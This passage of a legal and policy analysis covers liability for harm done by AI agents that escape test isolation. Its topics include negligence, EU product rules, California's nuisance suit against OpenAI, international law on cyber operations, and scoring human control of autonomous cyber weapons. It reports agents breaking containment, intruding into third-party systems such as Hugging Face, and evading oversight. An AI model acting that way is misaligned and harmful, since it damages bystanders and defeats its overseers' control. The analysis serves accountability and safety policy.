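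This also weakens the evaluator's incentive to be careful. If the victim in the worked example can recover only $100,000 of its $500,000, the evaluator's expected bill for 10,000 runs falls from $106,000 to about $21,000, barely more than the check costs. If half the victims also never find out, the bill falls further to about $11,000, and an evaluator that considers only its own costs would skip the check.

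### Is an operator responsible for everything its agent does?

Employers pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, the delivery company would not have to prove that the tester was at fault. It would not matter much that the login was out of scope, because the law generally treats employees as acting in the course of their work even when they break a rule to get the employer's job done.

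But an employer is liable for a wrong that the employee committed, and an AI agent is not a person who can commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the question is again whether the tester used the agent carelessly. Suing the retailer would probably work no better for the delivery company, because clients are not normally liable for the negligence of an independent contractor unless the work is especially dangerous.

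California's Assembly Bill 316 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury or that others share the blame, and the victim still has to prove a legal wrong.

### Product liability

Someone hurt by an exploding bottle has to prove that the bottle was defective, but not that the bottler was careless. American courts extend this rule to bystanders, so a third party could in principle use it against an AI developer if they first persuaded the court that a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead, but this was an early ruling in a case about a teenager's death, and other courts may disagree.

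The victim must also show a defect, often by pointing to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. For Mythos 5, a victim could point to the version that Anthropic trained to accept failure but did not release, though a court would also consider that the released version was more usable. Even when the defect is clear, product liability does not cover purely financial loss. Nor would it have helped Hugging Face much, because it covers things that companies sell or distribute, and OpenAI never released the research model behind the attack.

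The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Claimants under the new rules do not have to prove fault. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. The disclosure rule would help with the records problem.

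But the directive compensates only natural persons (people, not companies), and only for certain losses. They can claim for death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. The table assumes that a defective model released in the EU after the start date caused each loss.

| Victim | What the agent did | Compensation under the directive? |
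|---|---|---|
| A family | Deleted photographs from its home server | Yes, unless it can restore them for free |
| A wedding photographer | Deleted a client's pictures | No, because the data was professional |
| The delivery company | Deleted its order records | No, because it is not a natural person |
| One of its customers | Copied the customer's address | No, because copying neither destroys nor corrupts data |

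The customer may have a claim under the GDPR, which also covers distress. But that claim is against whoever controls or processes the data, which here is the delivery company. The company could therefore have to pay its customers for an intrusion by somebody else's agent, unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

It would have to rely on national law for its own losses. French law is more generous, since anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it and there is no general bar on claims for financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault in AI cases easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised product rules also have a gap for unreleased models, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

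### Abnormally dangerous activities

A firm that blasts rock near houses must pay for any damage it causes, even if it was careful. American courts generally reserve such strict liability for uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Running hacking agents without their safeguards is uncommon, but the known losses of 2026 were mostly not physical, and reasonable care would have prevented many of them.

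A developer's defense against strict liability can support a claim of negligence. Anthropic has argued that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. That helps against a strict liability claim because it implies that care can prevent the harm, but it also implies that somebody did not take enough care, which is grounds for a negligence claim. A victim can bring both claims in the same suit.

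### Public nuisance and California's suit

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. A state can sue to stop one even if it has suffered no loss. A private victim must show a special injury, different from everyone else's. A company that AI agents broke into could probably show this.

Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in homes. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it saw no limit to the state's theory of liability. OpenAI is based in California, where precedent is more favorable to a state bringing this kind of claim.

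California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, leaves room for up to 100 more, and makes two claims. The first, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance whose potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. The second is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

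Much of the case concerns foreseeability. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Infobae (2026), a Spanish-language outlet citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI allegedly carried on after the alert of 27 June, then repaired its infrastructure after an outage on 4 July and resumed testing three days after the outage. If the state proves this, it will have much stronger evidence of foreseeability than a leak in someone else's test would provide.

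The state alleges that OpenAI "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", and says that the company admitted this to the Attorney General's office. Infobae reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 cases publicly. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 cases and that nobody has separately confirmed them as attacks. Some may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, since the state also complains of agents that compromised the company's own systems. The state also alleges intrusions into foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information", but Australia's government said that the Medicare portal held no medical records.

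California is seeking an injunction, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations against each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents at Hugging Face as a violation, they would total $3.5 million. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not.

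The penalties would go to public funds. According to Infobae, the state alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs, and none of these remedies seems likely to pay for that work. An injunction could do more for future third parties if it required OpenAI to verify isolation before testing.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, he also cites the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the Attorney General. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, alleging that it answered subpoenas with little more than public material. Pusateri has a fair point about whom the state chose to sue, but the fact that other labs had the same problem is a weak defence to negligence,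 because a whole industry can be careless. No court had ruled on any of the claims at the time of IBTimes UK's report.

### Suits by people the agents did not attack

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to the Romanian news report *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* from Playtech.ro. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September.

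LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). With this wording, LASST tries to meet the knowledge requirement in California's computer crime statute, which also covers someone who knowingly causes the access. LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access and unsafe development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

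LASST's most immediate difficulty is that no agent attacked it. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it meets this requirement because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. The argument has some precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue after it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could answer that educating people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work. Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face would still bear its own costs, because private plaintiffs under this law can get injunctions and restitution but not damages.

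Four nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of alleged incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. The case rests partly on public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing anything more capable than their current best models. Even a judge who accepted every allegation about the intrusions might consider this a very broad remedy for badly isolated tests.

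### Dividing the loss

Several parties may contribute to one intrusion. Suppose a developer lends an evaluator a model without its cyber classifiers. The evaluator designs an exercise and hires another firm to run it. The agent escapes through an open connection, logs in to a third party's database that still has its default password, and deletes records. The loss is $400,000, and a jury divides the fault.

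| Party | What it did wrong | Share of fault | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Removed safeguards without checking the isolation | 30% | $120,000 |
| Evaluator | Told everyone that the exercise was offline | 35% | $140,000 |
| Operator | Did not watch the run | 20% | $80,000 |
| Victim | Kept the factory password | 15% | $60,000 |

The victim recovers $340,000. California law lets it collect all its recoverable financial losses from any one of the defendants, so if the evaluator is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the whole sum and then try to recover the other companies' shares from them. The contracts among the three companies may divide the cost differently, but they cannot reduce what the victim is owed.

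People disagree about how much to blame the victim. OpenAI and other technology companies signed a letter urging organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority". LASST treats the letter as part of an unfair practice in which OpenAI makes others pay for its unsafe decisions, and the California Attorney General likewise argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. Everybody should change factory passwords, but an evaluator can check one connection much more cheaply than every organisation on the internet can prepare for a capable attacker. A jury should also expect less of the chemistry teacher than of a bank, since reasonable care depends on the circumstances.

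### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. A victim would not have to identify the precaution the developer missed, which is difficult for an outsider and perhaps for the developer too. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to limit how much risky activity they undertake. Under negligence, an evaluator that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for any harm its agents still cause, whether it launches a thousand or a million.

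Weil is mainly concerned with disasters so large that no company could pay for them. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to one. Suppose each serious intrusion carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe (both numbers are invented). The expected catastrophic harm is then $10 million per intrusion, which a court would add to the ordinary damages. The developer would pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it. But nobody knows the probability, and a jury's guess could be off by a factor of a thousand. The award might also be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and $10 million would be 20 times a $500,000 loss.

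Liability does little for a victim if the defendant cannot pay, so Weil would also require insurance. Insurance matters most for small operators, such as a freelance tester with a very capable model. Insurers might also require useful checks, for example by refusing to cover a test until somebody had tried the connection. But they have few past claims on which to base prices, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from many operators at once.

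Insurance may not be available for catastrophic losses. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that four nonprofits cite a November filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite such a loss. This is a reason to limit compulsory cover to ordinary intrusions, but not to abandon it. Car insurance is compulsory in most places even though no policy covers every conceivable crash.

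The reply to Weil is that negligence law can already achieve most of what strict liability would. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), favours negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, because in several of them somebody had skipped an easy precaution, and the published reports make the next such negligence claim easier to win. Strict liability would also fall on careful evaluators, who might then test less.

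Supporters of negligence liability seem right about fault but too optimistic about compensation. The main weakness of negligence in these cases is that courts refuse to compensate losses that don't involve physical harm. Strict liability would not necessarily fix that, since its usual forms also depend on physical harm. A narrower change might help third parties more. Legislators could make operators pay the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing any system that their agent enters without permission, whether or not anyone was careless, up to an amount that an insurer would cover. Hugging Face could then recover the cost of its security team's two weeks of work, but a shop that only lost trade during the outage could not recover that loss. Careful evaluators would still pay something, but the cost would be predictable and the harm would have come from their own tests.

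### Should developers be exempt?

In 2026 Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would instead shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The shield would apply only if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so it would protect a negligent developer from liability for the largest losses. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. None of the known 2026 intrusions came near those thresholds, so the shield would not have affected their victims.

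The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, if the developers publish certain documents. The professionals would remain responsible. That is a reasonable bargain for clients, who chose the professional, but third parties had no say in that choice.

Supporters of such exemptions fear that open-ended liability would drive out small developers and make every release financially risky. Some US laws already limit liability for companies that meet certain conditions. Since 1957, federal law has capped the liability of nuclear operators, but it requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund so that there is money to compensate victims. Ohio gives companies a defence to some data breach claims if they follow a recognised security standard.

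An exemption for AI developers could require comparable conditions, such as verified isolation of test machines, prompt notice to victims and insurance for clean-up costs. The Illinois bill mainly requires developers to publish documents, and a developer can publish an excellent safety report even if its test machines are connected to the internet.

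## What do states and defenders owe third parties when they run cyber operations?

If a foreign army wiped the delivery company's server, the company probably couldn't sue, because national courts generally refuse to hear claims against other states over military acts. Its main protection would be international law, but states owe their obligations under that law to each other rather than to companies. In war, international law requires attackers to consider bystanders before attacking, but states disagree about which cyber operations it covers.

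The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the usual guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations. It was written by a group of experts led by the law professor Michael Schmitt, and it is not law because only states make law. Every expert had to agree to each rule, and the accompanying commentary records where they differed.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, explain its main rules on attacks:

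- Distinction: attackers may aim only at military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to check the target and minimise civilian harm, and must call off an attack if the expected harm becomes excessive.

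Unlike a penetration tester, who needs permission from everyone the test will foreseeably affect, an army may lawfully harm civilians who never consented, within these limits. A civilian company's property can also become a lawful target because of someone else's actions. If enemy troops secretly relayed orders through the delivery company's server, that use could make the server a military objective.

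The three rules apply in full only to an "attack", which a 1977 treaty defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A cyber operation only sends data, so the Tallinn experts looked at its consequences. They agreed that an operation is an attack if whoever launches it can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. They disagreed about whether a system that merely stops working counts as damaged.

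States also disagree. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 that mention the question in their published positions. Six require something close to physical harm, 12 accept that loss of function can be enough, and six leave the matter open. Israel, which is in the first group, also counts an operation that disables a system if physical damage is expected to follow, for example if cutting power to an airfield would make an aircraft crash.

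Only 11 states have addressed whether data is an "object" that the law protects. Seven say it is, two say it is not, and two want further study. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data could not be an object because it is intangible, while a minority wanted to protect at least the data essential to civilians' well-being. France treats content such as bank and medical records as protected, but not the data that makes systems run, as Schmitt explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Policy Approach for Addressing the “Cyber Attacks” and “Data as an Object” Debates* (2024).

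Biggio and Kastelic imagine an army attacking the power supply of two data centres with a wiper, a program that destroys data. One centre runs military simulations and the other holds social security records. The table also includes a case where the operation only copies data, which Germany does not consider an attack.

| Expected result | Strict view: physical harm required, data not an object | Broad view: loss of function is enough, data is an object |
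|---|---|---|
| Fires damage both centres | Attack; the army weighs damage to the civilian building and machines | Attack; the army also weighs the loss of civilian records |
| Records disappear but nothing breaks | Not an attack; the army must still take "constant care" to spare civilians | Attack; all three rules apply |
| The army copies records and leaves them intact | Not an attack | Not an attack, on Germany's view |

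Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent about whether, on the strict view, the army in the middle row must at least aim at a military target. They say in their general account that it must, but in their scenario they say that the principle of distinction would not limit it.

The strict view gives people who live on benefits very little protection against the loss of their records. Its supporters make the serious objection that the broad view would forbid operations armies have long considered normal, such as interfering with enemy media. Schmitt's Lieber Institute article suggests a compromise in which states would voluntarily spare essential civilian services. They would also refrain from operations whose concrete harm to civilians is excessive compared with the benefit, even if those operations don't count as attacks. This would protect people who cannot reach their bank accounts during an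 outage, but each state would judge its own operations.

### Sovereignty and harm from a state's own territory

States also run cyber operations in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply. The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that sovereignty is a binding rule, so a state can break the law by violating another's sovereignty. Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran and the Netherlands agree, according to the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre.

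The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) accepts sovereignty as a principle but finds no separate rule in it for cyber operations. For operations short of force, it relies on the ban on intervention, which covers coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself. Its examples are manipulating an election, undermining financial stability and targeting essential medical services. Wiping one delivery company's server would hardly qualify, so small third parties lose the most protection if the British view is right.

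States also disagree about due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. The Tallinn Manual treats it as binding, as do Germany, Japan and Costa Rica. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand call it voluntary, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*. Even a binding duty would have done little to protect the Medicare portal in June 2026 unless the US government knew what OpenAI's agent was doing. Such a duty would help more when a government has received a warning about an agent that is still running.

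A state that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. The UK government says that a state may take them only against the state responsible, and only to make it comply with international law, and that they must be proportionate. A hijacked server in an uninvolved country therefore does not justify countermeasures against that country. But the UK does not accept that a state must always give notice first, so the owner of an affected machine may get no warning.

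Nayak and colleagues point out that under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when an AI agent carries out the act. This rule is simpler than domestic criminal law, where prosecutors have to find somebody who intended the intrusion.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Both of these operations used programs that copied themselves from one computer to another, long before language models could run an attack.

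Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Before interfering with any machinery, it checked for particular Siemens control equipment and motor drives. Its developers also set it to stop spreading after a date in 2012. Even so, by late September 2010 it had infected roughly 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. It did not sabotage machinery connected to those computers, but their owners still had to find and remove it.

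The NotPetya malware began spreading in June 2017 through a tampered update to Ukrainian tax software. Many foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used the software, and the malware spread automatically through their internal networks to other countries. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. In 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Nayak and colleagues note that nobody has held the Russian state accountable.

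Stuxnet's conditions worked because its developers knew exactly what they wanted to break and a program could recognise it. The conditions limited the damage much better than the spread, and both matter to third parties. Releasing NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software did not confine it to Ukraine, although its developers may have thought this would keep most of the damage there. They also had no way to call it back.

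Under the broad view of data, a wiper that spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military records is an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, France also considers cyber attacks prohibited if their effects cannot be contained.

### Published criteria for responsible operations

*Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) argues that spying and sabotage will continue, so states should agree on better and worse ways of doing them. It contrasts two espionage campaigns. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into software that thousands of organisations used, but disabled it in nearly all of them without using it. In the Microsoft Exchange operation, Chinese hackers put backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find and protected them with easily guessed passwords, so criminals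 could use them too. The paper calls the Russian operation "somewhat responsible". Its unintended victims were safer than those of the Exchange operation, though they still had to investigate.

Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, published its own principles two years later in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023). The paper describes the force's operations as accountable, precise and calibrated. It promises predictable and controllable capabilities, several stages of approval, and oversight by ministers, judges and Parliament. The Record reports that the force contrasts its approach with "reckless" attacks such as NotPetya. The German foreign policy institute DGAP points out that there is no commonly accepted framework that both the force and its adversaries follow.

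The National Cyber Force generally does not admit to its operations, because ambiguity makes them more effective. A bystander whose system it damaged by mistake might therefore never learn who did it, however good the internal oversight was.

These criteria assume that people choose the targets. An agent that chooses its own would meet some of them more easily than others.

| Criterion | Could the agent meet it? |
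|---|---|
| Test tools before use | Only partly, because it can write new code during the operation |
| Select targets carefully | Yes, if people approve a fixed list, but then it no longer chooses freely |
| Avoid sensitive devices, such as medical equipment, as relays | Doubtful, unless containment keeps it off them |
| Set boundaries and keep a kill switch | Yes, while it depends on the operator's servers; programs it leaves elsewhere may keep running |
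| Keep criminals out of backdoors | Possibly, with technical checks on everything it leaves behind |
| Be predictable and controllable | Controllable perhaps, but hard to predict in detail |
| Get approval and keep logs | Logs are easy, but people approve a goal without knowing every victim |

An agent that depends on a hosted model has one clear advantage over NotPetya, because its operator can cut off its access to the model. Adams and colleagues also want self-spreading programs to examine their surroundings before acting, and write that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". That was reasonable in 2021, when a smarter program meant one with more checks like Stuxnet's. It is much less convincing now that the agents at Hugging Face and Mythos 5 have attacked strangers despite their intelligence. An agent's judgement can supplement a fixed check but should not be able to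 override one.

### Scoring human control

Nayak and colleagues try to measure how much control a state keeps over an autonomous cyber weapon, by which they mean a system that selects its targets and actions without a person approving each engagement. They score five things from 0 to 1: how well the state understands the system ($U$), can predict it ($P$) and can override it ($O$), how much time it has to intervene ($T$), and how well it can audit the result ($A$). The total is

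$$M = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.$$

The required score rises with the probability $\pi$ that the target is civilian:

$$M^* = 0.7\pi + 0.3\left(1-\tfrac{1}{R}\right),$$

where $R$ is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With $R=15$, a system needs 0.875 when $\pi$ is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The eleven real operations they examine score between 0.19 and 0.66. Stuxnet gets 0.44 and NotPetya 0.23.

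Like the paper's severity scores, the weights and case scores are only illustrative, and some look odd. The paper's scale gives zero for override if a system cannot be aborted. The paper says NotPetya had no built-in abort, yet scores it 0.29, the same as Stuxnet. The formula is also flawed because a perfect system would score 1 and pass even if the target were certainly civilian. The law forbids deliberately attacking such a target, however well the attacker controls the weapon.

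Their proposed treaty would make states responsible for harm their systems cause within the limits of their authorisation, even if no human chose the target. But a state could escape responsibility if its system had passed the threshold and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. That would leave victims of such actions worse off than under existing law, where a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their orders.

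### Can launching an agent make a civilian a target?

After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine called for volunteer hackers, and a channel that posted targets for them gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. The targets included banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services, so civilians were attacking services that other civilians used.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The UK government thinks this rule applies to civilians whose cyber operations amount to attacks. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) asks whether it applies to someone who launches an AI agent and leaves it to run unattended. The paper uses a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which the person's act must cause the harm in one step or form "an integral part of a concrete and coordinated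 tactical operation".

A volunteer meets this test by writing an attack program with a model's help and running it, or by approving each of an agent's steps. A volunteer might instead only tell a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a Russian military supplier's network, and let them choose the machines and methods over hours or days. Saito and colleagues conclude that the harm is then more than one step from the volunteer's instruction and that no other human takes part in the operation. Under the test, the volunteer therefore remains protected, as a weapons factory worker does.

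One objection is that someone who lays a mine doesn't choose its victim either, yet still takes a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues answer that the person who lays a mine or releases a worm has fixed its rules in advance, whereas an agent makes new decisions. The difference is real, but it seems strange that it should protect a volunteer who deliberately chose an enemy target. The volunteer would be protected only from military attack, and could still be tried for hacking.

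Saito and colleagues grade instructions by how much a person specifies, to show where the test fails. At Level 1 the person names the target, method and steps, at Level 3 only the target, and at Level 5 only an objective. They place their volunteer at Level 5, where they think the test fails. But the instruction names one supplier, which looks closer to Level 4, where they consider the test strained but still usable.

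They propose that companies hosting agents log this level for each deployment. The record would help ordinary third parties too, because it could show whether the operator or the agent chose the victim. The record would not cover volunteers who run agents on their own machines.

### Removing malware from other people's computers

A hijacked computer can harm others without its owner knowing. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of Exchange servers in the United States. The FBI sent each server a command to delete the backdoor and tried to notify the owners, but it did not repair the original weakness or look for other malware.

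The FBI had strong reasons to remove the backdoors. Public warnings had been out for weeks, and anyone who found a backdoor could use it. But the servers' owners had not agreed to the removal, and a bad command could have crashed a server that a hospital relied on. An owner who heard only that the FBI had removed a backdoor might also have thought the server was now safe.

The FBI took similar steps in January 2025, when it deleted a Chinese-linked spying program from about 4,258 computers in the United States. It first tested the command to confirm that it would not disturb anything else, which fits what Adams and colleagues ask of attackers. A judge had also reviewed the plan, but an American judge cannot consent for Germany. Running the command on a computer there without Germany's agreement could violate German sovereignty on the view that Germany and the Tallinn experts share, but probably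 not on Britain's.

### Private counter-attack and machine speed

Some companies want to go further and enter an attacker's computers to disable them or delete stolen files. Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action* calls for a clear US doctrine on when industry may take part in offensive operations, and says this would strengthen deterrence and reduce miscalculation. Companies often see an attack before any government does, and the police may take days to act. A victim that has located its stolen data understandably wants to delete it before somebody sells it.

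When the victim of a cyberattack strikes back, the main danger is to the owners of hijacked machines. If Hugging Face had struck back in July at the container the agents hijacked from a Modal customer, it would have damaged another victim's application and perhaps destroyed evidence pointing to OpenAI. A company under attack is also a poor judge of how much harm to strangers is acceptable. US hacking law makes no general exception for victims who strike back, and this seems right.

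AI agents make the problem worse even if their error rate is lower than people's, because they act on many more machines. In a hypothetical example, a human analyst assesses ten suspicious machines an hour and wrongly disables 5% of them, while an agent assesses 10,000 and wrongly disables 1%. The agent wrongly disables 100 machines an hour, while the analyst averages one every two hours. Two companies' agents could also mistake each other's counter-attacks for new attacks and escalate before anyone at either company noticed.

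Defenders need speed because an attacking agent can spread through a network within hours. Nayak and colleagues observe that autonomous defences often lack a real-time override because speed is their whole purpose. They found no publicly disclosed government defence system that acts without an analyst's approval, so they devised a hypothetical one that has a kill switch and cannot disrupt or destroy anything outside the government's own networks. It scores 0.91, below the score required for wholly civilian targets, and three AI raters gave it 0.80 to 0.82.

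The limit to the defender's own networks is worth copying regardless of the score. An agent can safely block a suspicious address within seconds, because a mistake only cuts off the owner's connection, which the defender can soon restore. But a judge should still decide whether the agent may enter the machine. The judge could approve one tested command for every machine with a particular infection, as one did in 2025, and an agent could then run it quickly, but a judge can't properly approve a command that the agent has not yet written.
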